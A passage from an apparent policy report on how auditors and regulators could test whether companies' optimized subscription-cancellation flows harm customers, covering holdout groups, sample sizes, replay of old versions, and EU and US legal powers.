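A company could also leave sessions out of the log. To check for this, the auditor can make her own visits and look for them in the log. If the log omits one session in 20 at random, 59 visits give her a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. A log checked this way would help with collecting traceable data and finding deception that isn't visible on the interface, which Rossi and Parkin count among the tasks where software could help regulators most.

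### A group the optimizer never touches

A holdout group gets a plain cancellation flow that stays fixed while the optimizer tunes the flow for everyone else. The company assigns customers to this group at random and keeps them in it every time they try to cancel. It should assign each customer when she opens her account page, because a badly named link can stop her before she reaches the cancellation flow. Comparing the holdout group with the other customers then shows the combined effect of all the tuning.

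The company will want to give the plain flow to only a small holdout group, which makes the test slower. By the earlier sample-size method, detecting a fall in completion from 90% to 85% takes about 690 people per group. With an even split, the video company would reach the required 1,380 attempts in about six weeks. If only 5% of customers get the plain flow, the test needs about 6,070 attempts, which would take six months. Only about 300 of those people would be in the holdout, so the test would reduce retention less, but customers would stay on a possibly harmful flow for much longer.

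A holdout fails if the "plain" flow is itself laborious, so the auditor should test that flow separately. It also fails if the company emails extra offers to holdout customers or quietly moves the valuable ones out of the group.

To separate customers who were persuaded to stay from those who gave up on cancelling, the company could wait a month and ask everyone who stayed whether they want to keep the subscription. The figures below are invented.

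| Per 1,000 who started to cancel | Plain flow | Tuned flow |
|---|---|---|
| Still subscribed | 100 | 150 |
| Of those, still want to leave | 30 | 75 |
| Of those, want to stay | 70 | 75 |

The tuned flow kept 50 more customers, but only five more who wanted to stay. Many people won't answer when asked whether they wanted to stay, so the auditor should report how the result would change if everyone who didn't answer wanted to leave, and if none of them did. She should also compare how long customers took, keeping those who never finished in the data and marking them as unfinished.

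### Small groups and old versions

Finding harm to a small segment of users takes many more people. If the segment makes up 5% of users, finding a five-point fall within it takes 690 of its members in each comparison group, so each group needs 690/0.05 = 13,800 customers overall. The video company would need more than two years to collect 27,600 cancellation attempts for the two groups, and its optimizer would have changed many times by then. Recruiting 1,380 people from the segment and asking them to cancel would be quicker.

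Larger harms are much easier to detect if the auditor knows which segment to check. Suppose completion in that segment falls from 90% to 50%. The overall rate drops by only two points, which takes about 3,800 people per group to detect. Within the segment, the auditor would need only about 25 people per group, which corresponds to about 500 customers per group overall.

If an auditor checks 24 independent segments, each with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, she has a 71% chance of at least one false alarm even if the tuning harms nobody. A stricter threshold fixes this, but nearly doubles the number of people needed in each segment. It seems better to test a few segments chosen in advance, starting with segments based on the optimizer's own scores. If the software predicts who is likely to leave, the auditor can compare customers with high and low predictions. She will still miss groups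 that the company doesn't record, such as people who read with difficulty.

The auditor also needs to replay flows that customers no longer see, so the company has to save each variant's code, text and images, along with the rule used to select it. For its own agent, the company has to save the model version, private instructions, policy documents, connected tools and settings. The auditor can then send the same opening messages many times to both old and new versions.

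Replay can also show which part of an update caused a change in behavior. Suppose an update changes both the model and its instructions, and the share of replies with false statements about customers' rights rises from 2% to 12%. If the share is 3% with the new model and old instructions, and 11% with the old model and new instructions, then the new instructions caused most of the increase.

Some replays will be impossible because the supplier has withdrawn the model. Others become inaccurate after the agent's first reply, because if that reply differs from the original, a real customer would have responded differently. Saved transcripts remain the best evidence of what the agent told people.

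### Limits and repeats

The auditor should agree on limits with the company, or take them from the regulator, before she sees any results. Awakan and colleagues observe that a company can defend each added step individually, while the harm comes from the steps combined. A fixed limit on the total number of steps and prompts avoids arguments about each one. But an optimizer can still add friction through delays or wording, so there should also be a limit on outcomes, such as a completion rate no more than two percentage points below the holdout's.

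The company should have to show that it is within that limit. If 90% of people finish in both groups, with 690 people in each, the data are still compatible with a fall of about three percentage points. Ruling out a fall of more than two points takes about 1,730 people per group. However, a company that is allowed to lower completion by two points will probably do so.

The audit should start again whenever the company changes the target, the customer data, the model or its instructions, or lets a model write new variants. A bandit also changes without any update, so the audit should run on a regular schedule too. Each audit should compare the current version with the plain flow rather than the previous version. Otherwise, five updates that each lower completion by two points would all pass, even though together they lower it by ten.

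If the company tests each week's new customers at the usual 5% threshold, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Weekly checks therefore need a stricter threshold, which makes them slower to catch small harms.

### What each level of access can prove

Few auditors will get everything described so far.

| Access | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public testing | What a given account saw on a given date | How many customers saw it, and how many gave up |
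| Donated user data | That real customers, some with long histories, met a given flow | How common it is, because donors volunteer |
| Company logs | Who saw each variant and how often they finished | Whether the log is complete, and what flows nobody saw would have done |
| Control of experiments | How far the tuned flow changes outcomes compared with a plain one | What the company does after the audit |

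Public testing can be enough to compare two routes through an interface, as in the French cookie cases. DSA Observatory's *Investigation* found that deleting a Facebook account was significantly harder than creating one.

Donated data might be screen recordings from a browser extension. European customers can also ask a company for the personal data it holds about them, which may include the variant it showed them.

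Logs can show cause and effect only where the software assigned variants partly at random. An auditor who controls the experiment can test the other cases, for example by giving the short flow to customers who would never otherwise get it. She should still keep some secret test accounts, because she needs them to check everything the company supplies.

### What European law provides

The Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest to requiring such an audit. Article 25 bans deceptive interfaces on services that publish their users' content or offers, such as social networks and marketplaces, but exempts the smallest. Tech Policy Press' *How have platforms addressed addictive design under the DSA* explains that the heaviest duties fall on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The video company isn't covered at all if it shows only its own catalogue.

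Article 37 requires these very large services to pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors have a right to all relevant data, including data about algorithms. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that auditors made little use of this right in the first reports, published at the end of 2024. The accounting firm EY didn't assess Facebook's compliance with the ban on manipulative interfaces, because the European Commission was already investigating. EY, KPMG and Deloitte also stated that they gave no opinion on the design or operation of algorithmic systems.

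The tests Holznagel describes were modest. In one, EY inspected a notice submitted through Facebook's reporting form and confirmed that Facebook had sent a receipt. EY had agreed with Facebook's owner, Meta, not to give legal interpretations, so its standard was largely the law's own wording, plus Meta's definitions. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of four of the first reports, also found inconsistent approaches and no advanced methods for complex algorithms.

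KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) reports that negative opinions on Article 25 fell from about 26% to 5% in the second round. The 5% was a single platform, which auditors marked down for infinite scrolling and time-limited offers. In another 15% of cases, the auditors reached no conclusion. In many of their comments, they asked for better documentation of policies and controls, so the fall could reflect better interfaces or better documentation. KPMG has audited TikTok and has an interest in how people see these audits.

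Neither Holznagel nor KPMG describes an auditor examining the experiments a platform uses to choose its interface. An auditor may have done so without the public knowing, because companies can remove confidential material from the published reports. Either way, auditors have no public example to follow, and *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) notes that they lack shared standards for testing these services.

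Article 40 gives regulators a more direct route, because they can order a very large service to hand over data and explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. Since October 2025, approved researchers have also been able to request non-public data to study risks to society in the EU. Those risks include harm to consumer protection, so a study of friction could qualify. Researchers can't use Article 40 to make a company run a new experiment or keep a holdout group.

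The EU's AI Act covers companies of any size. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to one they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, a system that learned manipulation from its training data or from feedback may be banned even if nobody intended it.

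That description fits an optimizer well, but the harm may not meet the ban's threshold, since an unwanted month of a video subscription costs one customer very little. A company could also dispute whether a simple bandit algorithm counts as an AI system. The ban also doesn't require regular audits.

For the video company, ordinary consumer law matters more. National authorities investigating cross-border cases can already demand documents and make test purchases under a false identity. The Commission coordinates some of this work, but Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reports that the Commission can't enforce the rules itself.

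The proposed Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission published on 11 November 2026, would change that. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces to every trader with an interface. The ban would cover designs "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", so an enforcer could act on a flow that nobody intended to be manipulative. The Commission could investigate widespread infringements and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

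The proposal also lists ten banned practices, including repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision and deliberately complicated ways to refuse (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). Subscribers would be able to cancel online in a few clicks and reach a human (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). Article 29 would ban any conduct that undermines compliance with the new digital rules (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). An enforcer might use it against an optimizer that meets a click limit but hides the cancellation link.

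None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply a year after it enters into force. Article 10 concerns the interface itself and doesn't require companies to log their variants or keep a holdout group.

### American demands and orders

No U.S. federal law requires companies to have their interface experiments audited. The FTC can demand documents and data from most companies it investigates, whatever their size, and state attorneys general have similar powers. Investigators have to specify what they are demanding, which was their difficulty with Amazon. If they don't know a project's name, they could instead ask for a list of every experiment since a given date that measured cancellations, refunds or retention, with its variants and results.

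Settlement orders can go further, though they bind only the companies and people named in them. Amazon's order requires the company to keep copies of its sign-up and cancellation screens. A future order could also require a company to keep the assignment log and a holdout group, which would let the FTC measure whether cancelling had become easier.

### Objections to opening the optimizer

Companies will say their logs contain trade secrets, and some logs do, such as which discounts work best on particular customers. To protect these secrets, an auditor can run her analysis on the company's computers and take away only the totals. Article 40 already lets a company ask regulators to amend a data request that would expose confidential information. The optimizer's target deserves less protection, since firms that sell retention software advertise what it maximises.

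Privacy is harder to protect, because the log combines people's viewing habits with their attempts to leave. The company can replace names with codes, group ages into bands, and delete individual rows after a year or so, while keeping the variants and totals for longer. Chat transcripts are more difficult to anonymize, because customers may mention an illness or a debt in their own words. Checking for harm to disabled customers requires data that the company probably shouldn't collect, but volunteers could give it directly to the auditor.

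Small firms can't do all this. In EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), three retail associations ask lawmakers to avoid new burdens on businesses that already comply. A shop with 40 cancellation attempts a month would need nearly three years to fill two groups of 690. An optimizer would also have very little data to learn from there, so the shop could use one plain flow and have a few people try it. If it rents an optimizer, the supplier could run one holdout across all its clients. Companies large enough for Chargebee's Smart Routing could run the test themselves within about six weeks.

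A holdout also raises an ethical problem, because the comparison requires other customers to stay on a flow that may be harming them. They would be on it without the audit too, and the holdout takes some people off it. Still, the auditor shouldn't assign anyone to a flow worse than the one the company already uses, and should agree beforehand on what result would end the test early. Customers who tried to leave and failed should get their money back. If the flow has no working way to cancel, the auditor can report that without running an experiment.

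Companies may also adapt to the audit itself. A company could recognise test accounts and show them the short flow. Using unannounced accounts and comparing the results with customers' own recordings help with this. A company could also behave well only during the month the auditor examines, which is harder when the holdout is permanent. If the company instead changes its flow to close the gap in completion, it has to let more people finish cancelling, which is the result the auditor wanted.

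The last objection is that the company pays its auditor. The DSA bars fees that depend on the result and limits how long a firm can audit the same service, but the service still chooses the firm. EY audited five of the eight social media platforms in the first round. X's auditor, FTI Consulting, assessed X's handling of risks despite an open investigation and reported many more problems. Holznagel acknowledges that X may have complied less. A regulator could choose the auditor and charge the company for the work. It could also obtain the log and repeat part of the analysis itself, which would cost much less than a second audit.
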